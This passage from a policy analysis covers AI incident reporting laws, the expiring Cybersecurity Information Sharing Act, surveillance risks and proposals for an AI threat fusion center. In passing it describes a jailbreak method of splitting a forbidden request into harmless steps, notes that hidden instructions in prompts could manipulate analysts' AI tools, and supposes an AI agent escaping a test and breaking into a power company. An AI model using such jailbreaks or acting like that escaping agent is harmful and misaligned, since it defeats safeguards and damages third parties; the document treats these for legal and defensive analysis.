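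The federal government could instead override the state laws. In a December 2025 order, President Trump told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would do so, according to Mondaq's *New Executive AI Order Mandates Minimally Burdensome Approach By States* (2025). The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would override state rules on incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, warned that the bill did not tie this override to the new federal duties. If a court struck down those duties, the state laws could remain blocked with nothing in their place.

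### China's rules on software flaws

China requires companies to report software flaws even if nobody has exploited them. Since September 2021, a company that makes software or network equipment has had to report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it. The ministry shares the report with the police and the national computer emergency team. The rules also restrict publishing details before a patch is ready and bar people from sharing information about undisclosed flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's maker.

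Early reporting can help the state warn other users, but it also gives the state a chance to exploit a flaw before anyone fixes it, and the company that reports the flaw cannot control which the state does. Microsoft said in November 2022 that Chinese hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws probably reflected the first full year of China's reporting rules. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, traced a path from the industry ministry's database to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. This evidence is circumstantial, since hackers could have found or bought the same flaws elsewhere.

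AI makes this more important because models can find flaws in large numbers. Z.ai's decision to announce its model's discoveries through state databases could give Chinese officials a steady supply of flaws. American companies may have a similar worry about their own government, because the October guidance calls for them to send details of incidents to the NSA, which both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones.

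### Compulsory or voluntary reporting

The best argument for requiring incident reports by law is that it captures incidents a voluntary system would miss. When reporting is voluntary, a developer can stay silent about the incident that would embarrass it most. The California Legislature found that not all developers' voluntary reporting was consistent and sufficient. Common definitions also make reports easier to compare. If one developer reports five incidents and another reports none, officials need to know that both used the same rules. Even then, the first developer may have reported more only because it has better monitoring.

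Employees can reveal some of the incidents that companies hide. California protects safety staff who report serious dangers to the state attorney general or a federal authority. New York's law has no such protection, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* noted.

Companies can be less candid when the law requires them to report. A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer pointed out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want the same information. A company's lawyers may therefore write as little as the law allows, and the state forms require very little. The danger is real because the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission sits on the task force that is asking for reports. The Justice Department's own AI task force, which coordinates criminal and civil cases, is also the department's main contact with the president's task force, according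 to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

Officials can also miss important reports if they receive too many. If only one in 20 of the organizations covered by CIRCIA reported an incident each year, CISA would receive nearly 16,000 reports, or about 43 a day. The state AI laws are more likely to have the opposite problem, because their triggers are so narrow that officials may receive almost no reports.

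The hardest choice is whether to require reports of near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts them as incidents, and PaperNotes's summary of the paper cites hospital studies in which fewer than 1% of safety events caused serious injury and 82% caused none. If AI is similar, a law that requires reports only after an injury will miss most of the warnings. But a duty to report every near miss would be hard to enforce, because outsiders rarely know that one has happened.

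EU aviation rules combine compulsory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details and protect people who report honest mistakes, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026). *AI incident reporting* describes how anyone in US aviation can report a near miss confidentially to NASA, a neutral body. AI companies' identities would be harder to hide than pilots', because there are so few companies. The more useful lesson for AI is therefore to send voluntary reports to a body that does not punish anyone.

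One proposal in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* would require reports of deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure, and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials, while keeping reports of near misses voluntary. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) suggests giving liability protection or credit from regulators to companies that disclose near misses. It would also extend the EU's Article 73 to all types of incident, which would improve coverage but could overwhelm the authorities.

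*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) treats the boundary between compulsory and voluntary reporting as unsettled. Reporting should be compulsory when a frontier model's weights are stolen or an AI agent enters an outsider's system, even if no one is hurt. Both events are serious and fairly easy to define, and waiting for an injury would leave the government less time to warn other companies.

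## Legal protection for information given to government

When a company reports a threat to the government, by choice or because a law requires it, a customer might sue over the disclosure, or a regulator might treat the report as an admission of wrongdoing. The main US law addressing these risks, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, gives companies strong protection when they share evidence of cyberattacks but almost none when they report a biological threat. The law will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it.

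The act addresses most of the concerns a company's lawyer is likely to have, but only for information that counts as a "cyber threat indicator".

| The lawyer's fear | Protection for a cyber threat indicator | Protection for other reports, such as suspicious biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over the report | Courts must dismiss them if the company followed the act | No general protection |
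| Regulators | They may not use the report against lawful activities | No general protection |
| Public-records requests | Officials must withhold the report | An exemption for confidential business information may apply |
| Loss of trade secrets | Sharing does not waive protection | Officials who leak trade secrets commit a crime |
| Antitrust law | An exemption for sharing with a cybersecurity purpose | No exemption |
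| Customers' privacy | The act overrides privacy laws, but the company must remove unrelated personal data | The company may hand over conversations only in limited cases, such as emergencies |
| Export controls | Unclear | No exemption for threat reports |

### How the 2015 act works

According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), Congress passed the act after discussing with companies and others what protection they needed to share information. Lawyers often call the act "CISA 2015", but it is separate from the agency CISA.

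The U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024) describes a cyber threat indicator as information necessary to describe or identify any of several things. They include:

- Malicious probing of a computer system for weaknesses.
- A security vulnerability, or a way of exploiting one.
- A method of defeating a security control.
- A method of tricking a legitimate user into helping an attacker.
- An attacker's remote control of a system.
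- The harm that an incident caused or could cause.

The last item on the list is any other attribute of a "cybersecurity threat", provided no other law prohibits its disclosure. A cybersecurity threat is an action on or through an information system that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. The definition excludes speech that the First Amendment protects and actions that only break a consumer service's terms.

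Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company may monitor its own systems and share indicators for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding any other provision of law". Before sharing them, it must remove any personal information that it knows is not directly related to the threat, either by reviewing the material or by using software. In the hypothetical case of the hackers targeting electricity companies, the AI provider could keep the hackers' account names in its report but would have to remove the name of an innocent customer who had used the same server.

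A company's legal protection depends partly on how it sends the report. The U.S. Code requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing an indicator, but a company that shares one with the federal government must generally use the Department of Homeland Security's intake process to be protected. This requirement doesn't apply to follow-up discussions about an indicator the company has already shared, or to talks with the company's own regulator.

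This is awkward for AI developers because the federal guidance of October 2026 asks them to send incident details to CAISI and the NSA, neither of which is part of the Department of Homeland Security. The president may designate a second agency to receive indicators, but the U.S. Code rules out the Defense Department, including the NSA. A developer that emails the NSA first may therefore lose its protection from lawsuits. It would be safer to send the indicators to the Department of Homeland Security and then discuss them with the NSA. The department must pass what it receives to other agencies anyway, in real time if the company used the automated system.

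Officials who receive an indicator may use it only for purposes listed in the U.S. Code. These include protecting computer systems, finding the source of an attack and responding to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm. They also include prosecuting fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets. Agencies may not use the indicator to regulate a company's lawful activities or to bring an enforcement action over them, although it may inform new cybersecurity rules. Officials must also withhold it when answering public-records requests.

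The restriction on regulators applies only to the indicator itself, so the act would not stop the Federal Trade Commission from investigating if it learned the same facts from a customer's complaint.

The antitrust exemption lets competitors exchange indicators and help one another investigate threats, but it does not cover price-fixing, boycotts or exchanges of customer lists. AI companies that compare suspicious accounts could fall outside it, because a file of account holders' names might be treated as a customer list and a joint decision to ban those people as a boycott. The companies would run less risk if they exchanged server addresses and malicious code rather than names, and each decided separately which accounts to close.

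### Three reports tested against the definition

The electricity case is the easiest. The hackers' server addresses and malicious code are standard cyber threat indicators, and their prompts about particular control systems probably show malicious probing. The provider does not need to prove that an attack took place, because a threat includes an action that "may result" in an unauthorized effort to do harm. The main doubt is whether every line of a long conversation is "necessary" to describe the threat. A lawyer would probably tell the provider to send only the relevant prompts.

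The second report is harder to classify. Suppose the provider warns CISA that users can get past its model's refusals by splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking steps, but leaves out the actual prompts. The act covers methods of defeating a "security control", which means a control that protects an information system or its information. Whether the warning qualifies may depend on what the refusals were supposed to prevent:

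- If they stop an AI agent from leaking a customer's files, they are clearly a security control.
- If they stop the model from writing malicious code, a lawyer could argue that they protect other people's computers.
- If they stop the model from explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, they protect people, not computers, and the report probably falls outside the act.

The lack of detail matters less, because the act does not require the prompts and "split the request into steps" describes a method. A warning that the model "can be jailbroken" might not describe or identify anything specific enough to qualify, so the sender has both legal and practical reasons to include more detail.

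The exclusion for terms of service also makes it uncertain whether the act covers jailbreaks. Someone who jailbreaks a consumer chatbot out of curiosity may have only broken its terms, which the act does not treat as a cybersecurity threat. But the act separately lists methods of defeating a security control, and it also lets companies share information to fix a vulnerability. The provider could therefore argue that the act protects its description of the method even if the user who found it was not a threat.

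The third report is about a customer who has spent a week asking how to make a virus spread more easily. The report almost certainly fails the test, because the customer has not threatened any computer system. The questions may also be lawful speech, or at most a breach of the chatbot's terms. If the customer had also tried to break into a laboratory's database, the act would cover the evidence of that attempt but probably not the questions.

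The act lets officials use indicators, after receiving them, to respond to a threat from a weapon of mass destruction. For example, officials could act on server addresses that led them to a planned chemical attack. This provision does not make a report about biology count as an indicator.

Copying a model through its answers is another doubtful case. Anthropic said the developers it accused had used fraudulent accounts, which helps to show their access was unauthorized. But they received the kind of answers any customer gets, and it is debatable whether collecting those harms the system's confidentiality. This may be partly why the Frontier Model Forum's director asked for legal guidance on the subject. Michael Daniel, the former White House cyber coordinator who now leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, thinks the current definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he said in Roll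 Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the act would "absolutely" benefit from definitions covering this kind of copying.

### Two lapses and another deadline

Congress wrote the act to last ten years, and it expired on September 30, 2025. Lawmakers revived it on November 12 in the bill that ended a government shutdown, but only until January 30, 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*. It lapsed again from January 31 to February 3. The next extension changed only the expiry date, moving it to September 30. The act now expires on December 11 after an extension in another temporary funding bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*.

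Companies can still share threat information during a lapse, but the act does not protect new sharing, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). A provider that found the electricity hackers on December 10 could report them that day with protection from lawsuits, but a report on December 12 would not be protected if Congress missed the deadline.

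The House has voted for a longer extension of the act, through 2035, in Section 1706 of its annual defense bill, MeriTalk reported. The section would also add definitions of AI and critical infrastructure, update the sharing procedures and require the government to keep the ability to share indicators in real time. None of these changes, as MeriTalk describes them, would make the act cover biological threats.

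The House passed the defense bill on July 22, but the Senate's version is stalled. A vote to begin debate on it failed on July 14, mainly because Democrats objected to the military action against Iran and the bill's overall cost. Separately, Rand Paul, the Republican who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, refuses to support a long-term renewal of the act without an amendment to stop federal officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech.

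Paul's concern dates from efforts by the agency CISA under President Biden to influence how platforms handled posts about the 2020 election and COVID-19, and has little to do with threat indicators. Roll Call reported that Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, accused him of confusing the agency with the act. Peters has proposed two ten-year extensions. One would leave the act unchanged, and the other would also have protected companies that shared information during the first lapse.

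Congress had not settled the matter in early December. It still had to pass a funding bill by December 11, and some lawmakers feared that the defense bill would fail for the first time in decades, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). Negotiators were considering combining the two bills. The White House had suggested funding the government until March 31, according to CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. A funding bill would not preserve the act unless lawmakers included an extension, as they did in the earlier funding bills.

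A long renewal may become more likely in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Paul loses his chairmanship. Peters is retiring, but Maggie Hassan, the next most senior Democrat on the committee, has co-sponsored his bill for a simple ten-year extension.

### Older laws that fill some of the gaps

A company whose report falls outside the 2015 act or arrives during a lapse can still use some older protections. The most useful is probably the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, which has no expiry date. Under it, a company can voluntarily send the Department of Homeland Security information about the security of critical infrastructure and ask for protection. If the information qualifies, officials may not release it under public-records law. Nobody may use it directly in a civil case without the company's consent, provided the company submitted it in good faith.

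The U.S. Code's definition of critical infrastructure information includes threatened physical or computer attacks on infrastructure and assessments of how well a facility could resist them. A warning that hackers plan to attack electricity companies would qualify, but a customer's biology questions probably would not, unless they mentioned something like a city's water supply. The company sharing the information must also keep it out of the public domain.

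Other reports may qualify for the Freedom of Information Act's exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information. In a 2019 case about stores' food-stamp sales, the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when a business normally keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. A developer should therefore get that assurance in writing before handing over test results. The exemption is less certain than the 2015 act's protection, because officials must decide whether it applies to each document and a requester can challenge their decision in court.

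The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. An employee who does so can face up to a year in prison and lose their job. This may deter deliberate leaks, but it does little to protect a company's information if a foreign government hacks the agency. A company cannot sue for damages under this law, although it can ask a court to block an agency's planned release.

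In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission issued a policy statement saying that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Hersman cites it as a precedent for sharing information about AI threats, though it contains nothing about pathogens. The statement describes how the agencies intend to enforce the law and does not bind courts or private plaintiffs. The agencies can also withdraw it, as they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. A lawyer would need to confirm that the 2014 statement is still in force before relying on it.

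Existing legal protections do the least to address companies' fear of violating export controls. US law can treat giving controlled technical information to a foreign citizen as an export, even if both people are in the same office in California. A developer that finds its model can help design a weapon may therefore need a license to show the details to a rival's foreign engineers or to UK AISI. Giving the same findings to cleared American officials is less of a problem. Hersman warns that the risk of civil and criminal penalties can make silence the safer choice, and says that Congress may need to change the law. The 2015 act's phrase "notwithstanding any other provision of law" might override export rules for a cyber threat indicator, but a company would take a risk by relying on that reading.

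### Closed meetings with industry

Companies also share information with the government in meetings, where they may speak more freely than in written reports. They can admit uncertainty, and officials can ask questions. But federal law generally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public and keep public records. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, a framework exempt from these rules. Electricity companies, banks and other operators could use it to discuss their weak points with officials in private.

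The department ended the council in March 2025, which made it harder for companies to know which conversations with officials would stay private. The value of the replacement framework, ANCHOR-CI, to AI developers depends on whether they can join and whether its meetings have the same exemption from open-meeting rules.

The 2015 act fills part of this gap. Under the U.S. Code, giving officials an indicator does not break the rules that restrict private contact with government decision-makers. But a wider discussion, such as one about how well developers screen new customers, could easily go beyond indicators.

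### When threat reports become surveillance

Legal protection for companies can weaken protection for their customers. People ask chatbots about their health, work and politics, and most do not expect the government to read the answers.

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that provide communication or storage services to the public from voluntarily giving the government the contents of customers' messages. The main exceptions are when the customer consents, when the company needs to protect its own rights or property, and when there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. Officials usually need a warrant to compel disclosure. Congress wrote the law long before modern chatbots existed, so exactly how it applies to them is unclear.

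The 2015 act overrides these limits for cyber threat indicators, but to report the biology questions, the company would probably have to rely on the emergency exception. If the customer wrote that he planned to release a virus in a subway next week, the company could tell the police at once. A week of odd questions about how viruses spread is a much weaker case, because the customer could be a student or a novelist.

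The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts government searches, does not normally apply when a company checks its own service for its own reasons. It can apply if the company acts as the government's agent. To decide this, courts look at whether officials required, encouraged or took part in the search, and whether the company had its own reasons for it.

Anthropic came close to this line when it trained its nuclear classifier with the NNSA's list of indicators. It chose to build the classifier and has good reasons of its own to keep bomb-makers off its service, so it is probably not acting as a government agent. That might change if officials required every developer to run the same program and send them the results. The president's task force moved a little closer to such a requirement when it called incident reporting a national security duty.

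In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's automatic filter had recognized one illegal image attached to an email, and the company forwarded the email to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. An analyst there opened the email and three other attachments that AOL had not examined. A federal appeals court held that the center was a government body or agent and that opening the email was a search. The same problem could arise if an AI company's filter flagged one message and the company sent officials the customer's entire chat history. If a court decided that the officials had needed a warrant to read the rest, prosecutors might not be able to use it as evidence.

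If a company reported everyone its filter flagged to the government, it would report many innocent people, even if the filter were accurate. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users and 100 of them are planning a serious attack. A filter that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 90 attackers and about 100,000 innocent people, so fewer than one in a thousand of the people reported would be planning an attack. Human reviewers at the company could remove many of the mistakes before the company reported anyone, but this would be slow and expensive.

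The 2015 act limits this danger for cyber reports. Agencies must limit how long they keep indicators and promptly destroy personal information that they know is unrelated to a permitted use. WilmerHale's *Critical National Security Law, CISA 2015, Set to Expire* (2025) argued that broad government collection of data crossing private networks would be unlikely to meet the act's requirements. But the permitted uses go well beyond stopping cyberattacks. For example, prosecutors may use an indicator in an ordinary identity-theft case.

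Hersman would keep her proposed center out of both domestic law enforcement and foreign intelligence collection. That would reduce the temptation to use threat reports for other purposes, but only if the agencies that received the center's reports followed the same restriction. A simpler protection is for companies to send patterns first and identify customers only in an emergency or after officials obtain a court order.

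### Whether safe harbors protect negligence

A safe harbor legally protects people and organizations from liability or penalties for sharing information in a specified way. One objection is that a careless company could escape the consequences of its own failure by reporting it.

The objection is weak against the 2015 act's protection from lawsuits, because that protection covers only the sharing of information. In the earlier example, the developer had left an internet connection open, and an agent escaped from a test and broke into a power company. If the developer reported the agent's methods correctly, nobody could sue it for sending the report, but the power company could still sue it over the break-in.

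The objection is stronger against the limits on regulators and public access. A regulator could not use the report against the developer for conduct that was careless but lawful, and journalists could not obtain it. The regulator could still demand the developer's logs if it had the legal power, but it might not know what to ask for. The act also creates no duty to warn anyone, so the developer could receive this protection without warning the power company.

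The act does not, however, protect a company that has committed a serious crime. Officials may use indicators to prosecute computer fraud, which could make a developer nervous about reporting that its own agent broke into someone else's system. Most such crimes require intent or knowledge, so an accidental break-in may not count, but the developer's lawyers would want to be sure of that before sending the report.

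Broader safe harbors are harder to justify. Hersman wants protection for companies that share in good faith, and firewalls to prevent punitive use of what they share. The 12-month limit on liability that officials urged at the task force's November meeting could go further. If it covered claims for the damage itself, victims might have to bear losses caused by a developer's carelessness.

The evidence that legal protection increases sharing is mixed. Experts told the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies hesitated to share information about AI tools, Bureaucracy Times reported. The 35 business groups that lobbied for section 1706 also said that fast sharing depends on legal certainty, but their members would benefit from the protection whether or not they shared more. Roll Call reported that Daniel, whose members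 share threat information professionally, had not seen "too much change" without a long-term extension. He thought the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting.

Daniel's experience does not show that the protection is unnecessary. The act lapsed only briefly, once for six weeks and once for a few days, and many companies probably expected Congress to renew it. His members also already had the legal agreements and habits that sharing requires. AI developers reporting a biological threat for the first time are more like the newcomers he worried about.

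Congress should therefore extend the act's narrow protection to reports about biological, chemical and nuclear misuse, with stricter limits on sharing customers' conversations. The protection should cover the report but leave the company responsible for any harm it caused. It should also depend on how quickly the company reports, so that a developer that hid a break-in for a month could not claim the same protection as one that reported it the next day.

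## Combining the evidence in one assessment

Analysts who combine public, company-held and classified evidence can miss a threat because each item looks weak on its own, or see a threat that isn't there because they count one item several times. US intelligence agencies have standards for sourcing and for stating uncertainty that help with both problems. But the United States does not appear to have a permanent center where AI companies and intelligence agencies do this work together, and researchers disagree about who should run one.

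### From a tip to an assessment

In an invented example, an AI provider finds 40 linked accounts whose users have been asking how to grow and store a dangerous bacterium. It reports the accounts to the government, and analysts go through seven steps.

1. They frame the question. "Are these accounts dangerous?" is too vague, so they ask whether the accounts belong to a state weapons program. They also list other explanations, such as a university laboratory, a criminal group or another company's safety testers.
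2. They record who first observed each item, when, and who passed it on. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) coordinates the US intelligence agencies, and ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* include one on sourcing, with a companion standard for public and commercial information.
3. They grade each source, and separately grade what it reported.
4. They check whether the items are independent or come from the same original observation.
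5. They estimate the probability that the accounts belong to a weapons program.
6. They state that probability in standard terms and explain how confident they are in it.
7. They write versions for different readers. Cleared officials might get the full reasoning, while the provider gets a list of further signs to look for.

Many Western intelligence services use the Admiralty scale, also known as the NATO system, for the third step. The grades below come from *Admiralty Scale*, a set of tags that threat-sharing software can use to attach the grades to each item.

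| Source | Reliability | Content | Credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

Analysts grade the source and the claim separately because a reliable source can pass on a false story and an unreliable one can be right. If the provider's past reports have mostly been accurate, analysts might grade its report B3, meaning that the source is usually reliable and the claim is possibly true. An F means that analysts can't judge the source's reliability, not that the source is bad. A small AI developer reporting for the first time would get an F because it has no record.

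### The example in numbers

Analysts begin with a prior probability, their estimate before they consider the new evidence. Suppose that about 1% of clusters like this one belong to a state weapons program. The analysts then have three items:

- The provider's logs show that the questions follow the order in which someone would set up production.
- A public procurement record shows that the firm paying for the accounts has bought large fermenters.
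- A classified report from an allied spy agency links the accounts to a military laboratory.

The analysts give each item a likelihood ratio, which compares how often they would expect such evidence if the accounts belonged to a weapons program with how often they would expect it if they didn't:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if a weapons program) / P(evidence, if not)

If the pattern would appear in the logs of 40% of weapons-program clusters and 5% of other clusters, the ratio is 8. A cluster with the pattern would still be unlikely to belong to a weapons program, because innocent clusters are so much more common, as innocent people were in the example of the chatbot filter. If 100 of 10,000 clusters belonged to weapons programs, the pattern would appear in 40 of them and in 495 of the other 9,900, so only about 7.5% of the clusters with the pattern would belong to a weapons program.

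To combine independent items, analysts convert the prior probability to odds, here 1 to 99, and multiply by each ratio in turn.

| Evidence so far | Ratio of the new item | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| Company logs | 8 | 8 to 99 | 7.5% |
| Public record | 3 | 24 to 99 | About 20% |
| Classified report | 10 | 240 to 99 | About 71% |

None of the three items would be convincing alone. The classified report, the strongest of them, would raise the probability only from 1% to about 9%.

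The result also depends heavily on the prior. If only one cluster in 1,000 belonged to a weapons program, the same three items would give about 19%, not 71%. Governments have few, if any, confirmed cases of such programs using chatbots, so the prior and the ratios would be educated guesses. Analysts should repeat the calculation with higher and lower figures and report the range. The calculation is still useful because analysts can see which guess matters most and colleagues can challenge it.

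### Circular reporting

Suppose the allied agency had no source of its own. The provider warned CAISI, an American agency passed the warning to the ally, and the ally sent it back in a classified report that hid the warning's origin. The ally would have repeated the warning whether or not it was true, so the report has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the probability stays at about 20%.

This is circular reporting, in which the same observation arrives again by another route and looks like confirmation. It can distort the Admiralty grades. An analyst who believed the ally had confirmed the provider's claim might raise its grade from "possibly true" to "confirmed by other sources", and the next reader would see only the higher grade.

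Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a foreign intelligence service sent the CIA several reports that Iraq had sought uranium from Niger. American officials later received separate documents describing a sale, but these were forgeries. A presidential commission reported in 2005 that the CIA had eventually judged the earlier reports to be based on the same forgeries.

Analysts of AI threats are especially likely to mistake two reports with one origin for independent evidence, because many of the people who pass information along have good reasons to hide its source. CISA anonymizes companies' reports, and spy agencies protect their sources. One remedy would be for the first agency that receives a tip to give it a random number that stays with it in every later report. An analyst who saw the same number twice would know that the two reports had one origin without learning which company supplied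 the tip. Without such numbers, analysts can look for identical wording or the same mistakes, or ask an ally that sent one of the reports where its information came from.

Evidence can also be partly independent. If the ally had checked the tip and found one modest fact of its own, the analysts might assign the classified report a ratio of 3, which would give about 42%. They need to judge how much the report adds to what they know from the tip.

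### Stating likelihood and confidence

Under ODNI's *ICD 203*, the directive on analytic standards, American analysts express likelihood in set terms. The Director of National Intelligence approved the standards in January 2015 and again in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*. The usual terms and their ranges are:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
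| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

With three independent items, the accounts "likely" belong to a weapons program. With the circular report, the result falls on the border between "very unlikely" and "unlikely". Britain uses a similar scale with different words and ranges, so an assessment shared between the United States and Britain should include the numbers.

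Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, while likelihood describes how probable the event is. A forecaster can be highly confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. In the invented case, the analysts might write that the accounts are likely to belong to a weapons program, then say in a separate sentence that their confidence is low because so much depends on one allied report. ODNI also tells analysts to explain the causes of uncertainty and, where appropriate, to name the signs that would change it. The analysts might say that they would lower the estimate if the fermenters turned out to be in a brewery.

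Readers may still misunderstand the confidence level. The National Intelligence University, which trains intelligence staff, found that the directive did not define the levels, so analysts and agencies used them inconsistently. One agency's "moderate confidence" could be another's "low". An AI company that had never worked with these agencies would find the labels even harder to interpret, so analysts should explain why they chose each level.

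### Moving data between classification levels

Governments usually move public and company data up to the classified system, because moving secrets down would expose them to people without clearances. Under the basic rule, which dates from computer-security research in the 1970s, someone working at a higher classification level may read material from a lower one but may not write to it.

In the invented case, the provider's logs would arrive on an unclassified network. Staff would remove personal details they didn't need, scan the files for malicious code and send them through a one-way link. A common design has a light transmitter on one side and only a receiver on the other, so nothing can travel back. Staff should also treat the users' prompts as untrusted text, since hidden instructions might manipulate an AI tool the analysts use.

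Results leave the classified system only after review. An analyst writes a version without the secret details, and a reviewer checks whether a reader could still work out the source. Software can look for classification labels and forbidden terms, but it may miss a harmless-looking date that only one informant could have known. If the provider knows that the unclassified evidence supports a probability of about 20% and officials tell it 71%, it can infer from the change alone that the government has strong secret evidence.

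The one-way flow makes it hard to ask follow-up questions. If an analyst asked the provider about one firm's payments, the provider would learn which firm the government was watching. Agencies can avoid this by collecting a broad set of records and searching them on the classified side, but then they hold far more data about innocent customers. Their copy also goes out of date. If the provider later learned that the accounts belonged to a university, its correction would have to reach everyone who had received the original tip.

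### Matching accounts without sharing customer lists

The group in the invented example may also have accounts with a rival provider. Private set intersection is a cryptographic method that could let two companies find the accounts they both suspect without showing each other the rest of their lists. In a common version, both companies use the same public function to convert each identifier x, such as a phone number, into a number H(x). Company A chooses a secret power a, and company B chooses a secret power b. They use a form of arithmetic in which nobody can practically work out the power from the result of raising a number to it.

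1. Company A sends B the value H(x)ᵃ for each account on its list.
2. Company B raises each value to the power b and returns the results in the same order. It also sends H(y)ᵇ for each account y on its own list, in shuffled order.
3. Company A raises B's values to the power a and looks for matches.

If x and y are the same phone number, both calculations give H(x)ᵃᵇ. Company A learns which of its accounts B also suspects, but it cannot read B's other entries. Exchanging only H(x) would be much less private, because a company could calculate H for every possible phone number and recover every number on the other's list. Google has used a related method to warn people about leaked passwords without learning the passwords.

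The method works only on exact matches, so a careful group can defeat it by using a different phone and payment card with each provider. Network addresses can produce false matches, since thousands of unrelated people may share one. A dishonest company could also add a journalist's phone number to its list to find out whether its rival suspected the journalist. The companies would need to limit the size of lists and have an auditor check that each entry belonged to a real suspicious account.

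A match is also weak evidence if both companies flagged the account after the same warning from the Frontier Model Forum. That would be circular reporting again, and the encryption would hide it. Hersman suggests that companies share anonymized data with a new center instead of with one another, partly to reduce antitrust risk. The center could compare patterns of behavior as well as exact identifiers, but companies would have to trust it with the data.

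### Hersman's AI Threat Fusion Center

In July 2026 Hersman proposed a permanent AI Threat Fusion Center, which the government would set up in partnership with frontier AI companies. It would have six main tasks:

- Share sensitive company data and classified threat data every day, and control who receives them.
- Combine technical findings with intelligence in risk assessments, giving priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that other bodies do not cover.
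- Test frontier models in classified settings, together with government partners.
- Give companies a consistent way to report signs of malicious or high-risk behavior.
- Assess the danger of releasing scientific data that could help both legitimate researchers and weapon-makers.
- Coordinate warnings in a crisis.

Her firewall would stop officials from punishing companies with information the companies had shared, and would limit the center to analyzing what others had gathered. Companies and government would govern the center jointly, so that both had a say in its work and received useful information.

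The center would start with biology and add other subjects later. Companies and agencies would share costs and lend it staff, and it would have its own secure offices and classified computers. It would work with allied bodies through a network, because Hersman thinks a fully joint center would take too long to negotiate. Officials and companies would sign agreements on secrecy and antitrust before the center opened, and they would rehearse for crises.

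She leaves open two difficult choices: where in government the center would sit, and what would happen if its company and government members disagreed. Her proposal is also broader than the gap she describes, because CAISI's agreements already allow classified testing. Her case is strongest on analysis, since no existing body appears to have a clear mandate to combine companies' reports of biological misuse with secret intelligence and return the results.

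The firewall has become harder to promise since she wrote. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 had already told ODNI and the FBI, which investigates crimes, to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). In October President Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, whose other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as AFP reported in *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Clayton then said in an interview that Americans wanted to know "the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026).

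One frontier developer's lawyers reportedly advised it not to work with the government on assessments of chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because doing so could lead to liability and regulation. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), a report for the Center for a New American Security, cites that advice as a reason companies may share less information in future.

### Other places to put the work

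In *After Mythos*, a paper for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and Covino proposed making ODNI the "federal fusion point" for information on AI risks. ODNI would collect the classified intelligence, while CAISI would contribute companies' reports and outside test results. ODNI would send warnings to federal agencies and industry at suitable classification levels. It would also develop a list of warning signs that a dangerous capability was approaching, each tied to a response such as tighter export controls.

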